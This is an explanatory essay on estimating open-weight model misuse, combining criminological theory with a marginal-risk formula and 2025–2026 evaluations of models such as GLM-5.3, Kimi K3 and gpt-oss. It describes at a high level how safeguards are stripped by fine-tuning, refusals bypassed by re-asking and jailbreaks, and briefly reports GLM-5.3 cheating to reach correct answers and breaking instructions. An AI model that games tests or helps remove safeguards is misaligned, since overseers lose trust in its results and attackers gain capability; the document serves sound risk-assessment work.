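# Estimating how many people would misuse an AI model if its weights were released

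## What releasing model weights changes, and how criminologists explain crime

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released such models. Researchers, small companies and hobbyists build on them, and so do some people who mean harm. Anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore has to consider, among other things, how many people would use the model to commit a crime and how many of those crimes would not have happened without it.

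Expert opinion does not settle how many people would misuse an open-weight model. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove such a model's safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harm), but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. People who favour open releases can cite the first point, and people who oppose them can cite the second. Both positions are consistent with the statement because it gives no numbers for either group.

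Suppose ten million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, wants to commit a certain crime with it. Nobody would notice 100 more people attempting online fraud, but 100 people attempting to release a pathogen would be an emergency. So a claim that few people would misuse a model needs to specify how many, for which crime, and how much the release would help them.

### What changes when the weights are public

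Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep them private and still let people use the model through an app, an interface that other software can call, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) on the company's machines. Publishing the weights gives other people the model itself. Most models released this way are not "open source" in the strict sense, because the developer usually keeps the training code and data private and may attach licence conditions. This makes little difference to misuse, because the weights are enough to run and retrain the model, and licence conditions will not deter a criminal.

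A company that hosts a model can log requests, filter answers, ban accounts, fix a weakness once someone finds it, and withdraw the model altogether. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are out. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

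People can modify a model for harmful use by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, deleting the code that blocks certain uses, or training it further to undo its safety training. This takes little data. A November 2025 update in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a technique meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training is harder to undo, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

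The modified models are also more useful to criminals, at least in tests. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that current models gave minimal actionable help with fraud and cybercrime unless the tester used advanced jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The most useful answers came from two open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. The experiment measured how much a model helps someone who asks, so it doesn't help estimate how many people would ask.

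Modification also matters because modified models can be shared, which weakens the reassuring half of the 2026 report's sentence. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it and upload the result. Everyone else needs only to find and download it. The 2025 update notes that numerous open-weight models already in circulation have had their safeguards disabled or been fine-tuned for specific harmful tasks. People's lack of skill at removing safeguards is therefore a poor reason to expect little misuse. Their lack of incentive, or of the other skills a crime requires, is a better one.

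People can also run an open-weight model on a private computer or a rented server, without opening an account with the developer. The developer has no logs of this use, so it cannot intervene or count the people who misuse the model. A company that hosts its model can at least search its logs for attempted misuse and publish what it finds. Direct evidence is therefore scarcest for open-weight releases, where an estimate of misusers matters most.

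The developer also cannot take the model back once its weights are released. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined people can find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

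These properties have already had visible consequences for at least one crime. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues in the 2025 update. The same properties also bring the benefits of open release. A hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, a small team can adapt a model to a minority language, and safety researchers can study the internals of a model they could otherwise only query.

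Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag on tests of hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The true gap may be somewhat wider, since *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private data and four to six months on tests with public data.

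### More crime without more criminals

None of this shows who would misuse a model. Criminologists have a long-standing approach to such questions that starts with factors other than the criminal.

Most theories of crime try to explain why some people commit crimes and others do not. In *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson instead looked at the conditions for a crime to take place. Under their routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target converge in time and place without a capable guardian. A motivated offender is a person willing to commit the crime if the opportunity arises. A suitable target is a person, object or system that the offender finds worth attacking and is able to attack. A capable guardian is any person or device whose presence makes the crime less likely to be tried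 or to succeed.

*Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a guide to crime theory for the British Home Office (Felson and Clarke, 1998), gives a neighbour, a doorman and a co-worker as examples of guardians. Guardians are seldom police officers, and they may protect a place just by being there, without meaning to. Felson and Clarke prefer "target" to "victim" because the victim is often somewhere else, as when a burglar takes a television while its owner is at work. A target's attractiveness depends on its value to the offender, its weight, its visibility and how easily the offender can reach it.

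Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States had risen steeply since the Second World War, especially in the 1960s, while many of the conditions that people blamed for crime were improving. Poverty had fallen and more people were finishing school. If deprivation causes crime, crime should have gone down.

Cohen and Felson's explanation was that daily life had moved out of the home. More married women had taken paid jobs and more people lived alone, so more houses stood empty during the day. The share of households with nobody in at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Household goods had also become easier to carry off. The lightest television in the shops weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. To test the idea over a longer period, they built a yearly index by adding the number of married women in the labour force to the number of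 households without a married couple, then dividing the sum by the total number of households. From 1947 to 1974, this index rose and fell with the official rates of burglary, robbery, assault, rape and homicide.

A statistical match between series that mostly rise together is not strong evidence of a cause, and much else changed in America in those years. But the mechanism is hard to dispute. More empty houses and lighter televisions will lead to more burglaries even if the number of would-be burglars stays the same.

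A provider that monitors its hosted model is a guardian in Cohen and Felson's sense, because it is present at every request. Publishing the weights removes that guardian from every copy that runs elsewhere. Harm could therefore go up after a release even if the number of people who wish to do harm stays the same.

The model itself is usually a tool, and the theory's three elements have no separate place for tools. Felson and Clarke call tools "facilitators" of crime, and their main example is the handgun. They argue that homicide rates in the United States are many times Britain's because handguns make a quick, deadly attack possible. They reject the explanation that Americans are more criminal, since American rates of burglary and car theft were lower than Britain's. A model that helps to write malicious code is also a facilitator. Its uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success,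 or in the harm done, from using it. This may be large for one crime and close to nothing for another, whereas a handgun does much the same thing for everyone who fires it.

Routine activity theory cannot provide a count of offenders. Felson, one of its inventors, acknowledges in the Home Office guide that it took the motivated offender as given and focused on the other two elements. That was sensible for explaining burglary, because American cities in 1970 had plenty of potential burglars. It is much harder to justify for mass murder with a biological weapon, where a shortage of people who want to do it may be the main reason attacks are rare.

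### Effort, risk and reward

Estimating how many people would offend requires some account of how they decide. In the 1980s, Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish provided one, the rational choice view, which treats offending as purposeful behaviour that adapts to the situation rather than mainly as a symptom of something wrong with the offender. *Modeling Offenders' Decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985) sets out what models of decision-making imply for crime policy. *The Reasoning Criminal* (Cornish and Clarke, 1986) is a collection that includes studies of shoplifting, robbery, commercial burglary and drug addiction.

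An offender can be "rational" in this sense while thinking for only a moment, with poor information, and weighing only a few of the drawbacks and benefits. Felson and Clarke add that immediate consequences count most, so the chance that somebody will step in on the spot matters more to the usual offender than a prison sentence some way off. Researchers have tested such ideas by driving burglars around and asking why they would choose particular streets and houses, or by walking through shops with shoplifters.

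Situational crime prevention comes from this view. It tries to change the setting of a crime rather than the offender's character, by making the crime seem harder and riskier, reducing the expected reward, and removing excuses. A steering lock adds effort, a camera adds risk, and a car radio that the owner can take indoors removes the reward. A roadside display that shows drivers their speed removes an excuse for speeding.

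An open-weight release can have the opposite effect on each of these. It lowers effort if the model does work that the offender would otherwise have had to learn or pay for. It lowers risk because no company is watching the conversation. It may raise the reward if one person can now attack many victims at once. It can also make the act easier to excuse, since a model without safeguards doesn't remind the user, by refusing, that the request is wrong. Cost can fall as well. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the price per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

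If the rational choice view is right, the number of motivated offenders depends partly on how hard the crime is. The effort barrier is the time, money, skill and trouble that a crime demands. As it falls, the offender base rate, the share of a defined population that attempts the crime in a given period, should rise. Felson and Clarke give the example of a shop that is easy to steal from. More people try to steal from it, and each of them gets away with more. An estimate for a model release has to separate these two effects, because showing that it would create a thousand new fraudsters requires different evidence from showing that it would make a thousand existing fraudsters more productive.

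Some experiments support the claim that opportunity affects who offends. In an American study in the 1920s, researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, to lie about having cheated and to steal coins. Most were dishonest some of the time, and only a few resisted every temptation. Other researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that passers-by were less likely to post the ones with money in them. These minor offences make it plausible that easier fraud means more fraudsters, but they provide very little guidance on crimes that most people would find horrifying however easy they were. Estimating how many people a given amount of effort deters requires evidence on the particular crime.

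Rational choice theorists divide car thieves into joyriders, people who want parts, people who want to sell the car, people who need it for another crime, and people who need a ride home, because each group picks different cars and responds to different obstacles. "Malicious users of AI" is a much broader category than "car thieves". A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, a professional fraudster and a member of an apocalyptic sect have almost nothing in common except the tool, so a single estimate covering all of them would mean very little.

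Under this theory, the 2026 report's contrast between ordinary users without the incentive and highly motivated actors is also less sharp, because whether someone has enough incentive depends partly on how much effort the misuse takes. A person who would never spend a weekend removing a model's safeguards might still download a version with them already removed. The number of highly motivated actors should change least when a crime gets easier, though a better tool may still make them more dangerous.

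### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

An offender who finds a crime blocked may switch to another method, target, place, time or type of crime, which criminologists call displacement. Critics of situational prevention long treated this as a fatal objection, arguing that a thief who finds one car locked will take the next. Rational choice theory predicts that offenders will switch only when the benefits of switching outweigh the effort and risk. Felson and Clarke point out that a casual shoplifter who meets new security at the local supermarket is unlikely to start snatching pensioners' groceries in the street. With AI models, the obvious form of displacement is a change of method. Someone who cannot get a new model might use an older open-weight one, jailbreak a closed one, or go back to a search engine. The substitution share is the fraction of would-be misusers who would get equivalent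 help elsewhere if the developer withheld the model. The higher it is, the smaller the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Studies of ordinary crime have usually found displacement to be partial, but they dealt with things like banks, car parks and street lighting rather than AI models.

A preventive measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or methods it covers, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. When a bus company in the north of England put cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, vandalism by schoolchildren fell across the whole fleet. This probably happens because offenders know something has changed but are unsure how far it reaches. Something similar could happen with AI if people who are refused by one model assume that others will refuse too. That is a guess, and a widely advertised model without safeguards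 would weaken any such effect.

### How far the theory has reached AI

Criminologists and security researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly to AI-assisted fraud and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, passwords or access). In *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, Dzuba (2025) sorted reported attacks by offender, target and missing guardian, and compared traditional attacks with ones that used AI. Dzuba argues that AI strains all three categories by automating the offender's work, making more targets worth attacking, and getting past guardians such as spam filters and staff training. Dzuba also asks whether an AI system could itself count as the motivated offender, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) goes further by testing AI models as the potential rule-breakers. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to count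 the human offenders who would use it as a tool. Dzuba's cases come largely from security companies' reports and news coverage. These sources can show how attacks change, but they cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unreported or how many people thought about one and gave up.

The decision to publish a set of weights has received much less of this treatment. The nearest work comes from AI security research. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that tests of what a model can do are a poor guide to its effect in the world. It proposes that evaluators who find a way to misuse a model should also estimate how often adversaries would use it and how much damage would follow. It expects financially motivated attackers to adopt AI where it substantially cuts the cost of what they already do, and attackers of several kinds to adopt it where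 it lets them target many victims at once. It also expects simple interfaces to enable attacks by people who previously lacked the skill. This is rational choice reasoning, though the paper does not use criminologists' vocabulary. However, the paper covers the use of AI for cyberattacks in general, and a decision about one particular release also depends on what those attackers could get without it.

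## Setting up the comparison between releasing and withholding

Withholding a model does not prevent every crime it could have helped with. People broke into computers and faked nude photographs long before they had language models, and some would carry on with older tools if a developer kept its weights private. Marginal risk includes only the harm that a release adds, so an estimate has to describe what would happen without the release as carefully as what would happen with it. Much of the disagreement about open-weight models comes from people making different assumptions about what would happen without the release.

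### The marginal risk framework

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called marginal risk the critical question for policy and judged the evidence on it quite limited. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then set out six steps for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They adapted the steps from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

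An analyst first defines the threat by specifying one kind of misuse, who might attempt it and how. A lone hacker and a state agency have different resources and would use different methods. The next two steps are to ask how much of this harm already happens without open models and what already limits it, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse images. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the existing harm. The fifth is to ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, since defences change too, sometimes with help from the same models. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer, such as how quickly models will improve or get cheaper.

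Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse, one of which was automatically searching software for security flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders could run the same tools on their own code. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the search with open models, and rated the marginal risk as low.

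The other was making sexual images of real people without their consent. This was also an old problem, since Photoshop could do it and a Telegram bot had used earlier machine-learning techniques to produce more than 100,000 such images. But people could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no technical skill could then run it on a phone or laptop. Large platforms can take the images down, but they mostly can't be removed from anonymous and encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't explain the difference between the two.

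Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies against the six steps, one each on phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven were incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk. The gaps did not show that the risk had stayed the same, either. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) presents an MIT study as a cautionary example of leaving out the comparison with web search or closed models.

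Researchers have not closed this gap since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what people already have. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, jointly produced the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM series of open-weight models.

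### How the baseline changes the answer

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how much depends on the comparison between releasing and withholding. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks of safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it did so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

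If the baseline is a world with no AI, all the help GLM-5.3 can give an attacker counts as an effect of its release. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of this sort, in which attackers make little or no use of AI. This baseline is useful for estimating how much harm AI adds to cybercrime overall, but it overstates what one more release adds, because attackers had other models before August.

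Using web search as the baseline excludes from the estimate any help a person could have found online. This matters most for models that mainly pass on information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which the language models of the time did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Web search is a poor substitute for a model that does the work itself. A website can explain how an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) works, but it can't write one for a particular browser and keep testing it until it runs.

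Closed models are a trickier baseline, because what they can do differs from what a criminal can get them to do. Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, tested GLM-5.3 on 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to figures relayed in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times. These similar scores don't show that GLM-5.3 added almost nothing to what criminals could do, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders.

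Safeguards widen the difference further. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the paper rightly compares what an attacker could get from each model in practice.

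The last baseline is the set of open-weight models that people can already download. ExploitBench is a public test on 41 recent flaws in the same part of Chrome, and a model scores for each stage it reaches towards full control of the program. KIberblick reports Z.ai's own figures as 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% in tests in July. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI.) So GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond the open models of early summer. A developer who released an equally capable model in October would have added very little, because people could already download GLM-5.3.

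For a decision about a single release, the right baseline is whatever would-be misusers would have used if the developer had withheld the weights. That is usually a mixture of these baselines, because different people would use different tools.

### A formula for added harm

The harm from one kind of crime in one year is a sum over groups of people:

Yearly harm = sum over groups of N × m × a × p × h

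| Symbol | Meaning | How a release can change it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people in the group who are able to try | More people have the skill, money or equipment they need |
| m | Share of them who try in a year (the offender base rate) | The crime takes less effort or carries less risk, so more people think it worthwhile |
| a | Attempts per year by each person who tries | The model does work that used to limit how often one person could try |
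| p | Chance that an attempt succeeds | The model supplies a missing skill, or helps defenders block the attempt |
| h | Average harm from each success | One success reaches more victims or does more damage |

Murray and colleagues use nearly the same factors: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Splitting the number of attackers into N and m separates the people who could commit a crime from those who want to, a distinction most tests of AI models leave out. The split requires a clear definition of "able to try". For example, few people can run GLM-5.3 at home because it needs hardware that can hold at least 217 GB, but N should also include people who could rent a server or use a copy that someone else hosts.

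Every factor is uncertain, so a single number for each would give false precision. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. This produces a spread of possible harms, and the analyst can see which factor accounts for most of it. In an estimate of misuse by a new group of people, that factor will often be m.

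Yearly harm is still only a description of one world. The harm that a release adds is

Added harm = (yearly harm with help of this kind − yearly harm without it) × (1 − s) × T

Here s is the substitution share, so 1 − s is the fraction of would-be misusers who would find no equivalent help elsewhere. T is the number of years until an equivalent model appears anyway. "Help of this kind" means help from any tool about as good as the model.

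Under that definition, the "without" world should contain web search and weaker models but nothing equivalent to the released model, because s already accounts for equivalent tools. An analyst who measures the difference against the best existing open model and also multiplies by (1 − s) discounts for the same alternatives twice and underestimates the added harm.

The substitution share also has to account for how much harm misusers would do, not just the number of misusers. If nine in ten would find an equivalent tool, but the one who wouldn't would do most of the damage, the discount is much smaller than 90%. When groups differ this much, it is better to give each group its own s inside the sum.

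T is the factor with the most direct evidence. If a company published the weights of one of the best closed models, the usual lag of open models behind closed ones would roughly indicate how long that model would stay ahead of other open models. For general capability, Epoch AI puts that lag at four months on average since January 2026, shorter than the lag it found for hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. T can be much shorter for a model that leads only other open models. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the more capable Kimi K3 by 27 July, about six weeks later. All these lags depend on other developers continuing to release models, and T would grow if they stopped.

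The difference in brackets is negative if defenders reduce p faster than attackers raise it, and the release then lowers yearly harm from that crime. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The formula leaves out every other benefit of a release, though, and covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same two limits in their framework.

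### Why willingness and success depend on each other

The value of m depends on p. According to rational choice theory, people are more likely to attempt a crime when they expect it to work, so a model that raises p will usually raise m too. Experts therefore can't estimate the two independently, even though the calculation multiplies them as separate terms.

The people it draws in will also differ from those already committing the crime. Suppose that a share m₀ of a group would try without the model, and that each of their attempts would succeed with probability p₀. With the model, the same people succeed with probability p₁, and a further share of the group, Δm, joins in. The newcomers succeed with probability q. If everyone makes one attempt, the number of successes per person in the group rises by

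m₀ × (p₁ − p₀) + Δm × q

The first term covers existing offenders who have become more effective, and the second covers new offenders. Testing how much a model helps while holding the number of criminals fixed misses the second term. Multiplying the new, larger number of criminals by p₁ can overstate the second term, because it assumes that beginners do as well as experienced offenders. That is unlikely if beginners previously stayed away because they lacked the skill, but it becomes more plausible as models do more of the work and q moves closer to p₁.

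Averages across a whole population can mislead even when nothing changes. Suppose the only people able to make a dangerous pathogen are scientists who don't want to hurt anyone, and everyone who does want to lacks the skill. The average willingness and the average chance of success are both above zero, so multiplying them predicts some attacks, even though nobody would carry one out successfully. The worry is that a capable model could make some people both willing and able. An analyst can only detect this by keeping the groups separate, which is why the formula is a sum over groups.

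### Worst-case testing as a first screen

Estimating five factors for every group is a lot of work, and it is unnecessary if a model can't do anything dangerous that existing tools can't. Developers can check this before release by testing what a capable attacker could do with the model.

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models typically estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can change it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead took the attacker's role and trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

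Their imaginary attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team first used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and collected specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

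OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below its "High" threshold for danger. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

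Training for hacking barely helped. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too early, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

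The choice of comparisons pushed this result in both directions. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But for the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. A real attacker might get less, and then gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. Wallace and colleagues also note that they compared only test scores. Two models with the same score can differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up, and either difference could matter to a criminal.

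The experiment measured an approximate upper bound on p for a very well-equipped attacker. It provided no information about N or m, but that information was unnecessary because the model seemed to add so little.

For hacking, the result is already known. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than breaking into a well-protected company. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program. A month later, GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Vonk describes an Anthropic session in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an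 hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks successfully but broke its instructions in separate tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, says the model got some of its right answers by cheating. Even so, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a real browser is hard to attribute to a quirk of the test.

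The public 2026 evaluations are more alarming than the gpt-oss study, but less thorough in drawing out what the models can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did not test any version of the model with its built-in safeguards removed. AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open models it tested in July, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. For hacking, leaving the safeguards in place may not matter much, since GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to check for refusals. It matters more in biology, where a model that refuses some questions can look safer than it would be after an attacker retrained it.

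Removing safeguards may also take far less money than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Retraining a model to be better at a particular crime is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

### When the number of offenders matters

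If the worst version of a model gives attackers nothing beyond what they already have, the difference in the formula is zero, and the number of people who want to misuse the model doesn't matter. This was roughly OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss. But the argument requires a difference of exactly zero, and tests can only show that it is small. A small improvement multiplied by a very large number of fraudsters could still be a lot of fraud. The argument is therefore safest for crimes that few people attempt, or for which existing tools are clearly better.

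Crimes where a single success would be intolerable, such as releasing a pathogen that starts a pandemic, are at the other extreme. The expected number of successes per year is N × m × a × p, which, when small, is close to the chance of at least one. If society would accept a yearly chance of one in a thousand, and one attempt in ten would succeed, the limit is one attempt per century. No survey or crime record could establish that the true rate is below that, because even a century without an attempt would be consistent with a rate several times higher. The risk may therefore be unacceptable even if an estimate of "very few people" is right.

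The count can still help here, because evidence that the rate of attempts is well above the limit would be a strong reason to withhold the model. But a developer arguing that release is safe will usually do better to show that p is tiny, for instance because the model can't help with the hardest practical steps.

Most misuse falls between these extremes. GLM-5.3 clearly adds something to what attackers had before, and most individual hacks are damaging but survivable. Whether the total harm is tolerable depends heavily on how many people start using the model to hack, how often they use it, and how many of them were already hacking with something else. The same goes for fraud and for sexual images of real people. Even the most thorough capability test can't settle these cases. Two people who agree on every test result could reasonably disagree about the release if one expects a few hundred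 new offenders and the other expects a hundred thousand.

### Small additions that accumulate

Considering only marginal risk can hide a large total increase in risk when many developers release models one after another. Each model may be only slightly better than the last, so each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk. After ten such releases, attackers may have far better tools than they started with, although no single release looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is in itself, alongside marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also point out that small increases compound.

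The biology results for gpt-oss show that the marginal difference between models can be tiny even when their absolute level of capability is high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that on the test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

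The formula makes the problem worse than a series of small steps, because the added harms it gives for each release can sum to much less than the harm the releases add together. Suppose two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week. If either had held back, nearly everyone would have used the other's model, so s is close to 1 for each company and the added harm from each release is close to zero. But the two releases together added all of the harm.

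Rules that compare a model with the best closed models have a similar flaw. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter checks for releases well below them. As closed models improve, a model can qualify for the lighter checks even if it is more dangerous than any model that existed a year earlier. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

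One reply is to compare every release in a given period with the same earlier baseline, such as the open-weight models available on 1 January 2025, or a world with little or no AI, as in Murray and colleagues' method. A long series of small steps then adds up to a large one, and no developer can report a smaller effect because a rival released something similar last month.

Measuring against a fixed baseline overstates how much harm the latest developer caused, because it counts harm that people would have done anyway with the earlier models already on their computers. The baseline also becomes harder to measure over time. Once most attackers use AI, nobody can observe how much harm they would do without it, and defences will have changed too.

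The two baselines suit different decisions. A company that is deciding whether to publish one model and can't influence its rivals needs the moving baseline, which shows what its choice changes. A government setting rules for all developers, or a group of companies able to agree on a common limit, can change the whole series of releases, so it should measure the series against a fixed baseline. A large developer falls between these cases. If its releases encourage others to publish sooner, or give them a better model to build on, its choice also affects T and s for later models, and a calculation that treats both as given will underestimate the harm its release adds.

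## Describing who might misuse the model

The formula for yearly harm begins with N, the number of people in a group who are able to try a crime, and m, the share of them who do try in a given year. Both numbers depend on how the analyst defines the group. Suppose 50 people a year try to misuse a model in a certain way. That is one in 200,000 of the model's ten million users, or one in 100 of the 5,000 users with the right training. Both rates are correct, but an analyst who applies the rate for trained users to all ten million will predict 100,000 attempts instead of 50.

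People who use a label as broad as "malicious actor" can easily overestimate the threat. If they pool teenagers who make fake nudes with state weapons programmes, they may count as many attackers as there are such teenagers and assume each is as capable as a government laboratory. It is also easy to underestimate the threat, for example by treating a test that showed a model is useless to beginners as reassurance about trained chemists, who weren't tested.

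### How developers describe attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, surveys the twelve AI developers that had published frontier safety policies by April 2026. In such a policy, a company says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research non-profit, compares the same twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Zhang collected every description of an attacker that the policies gave for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

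AI companies vary widely in how they describe who might misuse their models. Magic imagines a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing power and wants to break critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for hacking. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but elsewhere simply mentions "terrorists" and "professional hackers". Anthropic describes several kinds of attacker for weapons but none for hacking. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe none for either.

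Vague labels for attackers make it hard to design a test. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who makes 100 has about an 87% chance. Zhang points out that the right number of attempts depends on the attacker's time and money, and a label such as "low-skilled" specifies neither.

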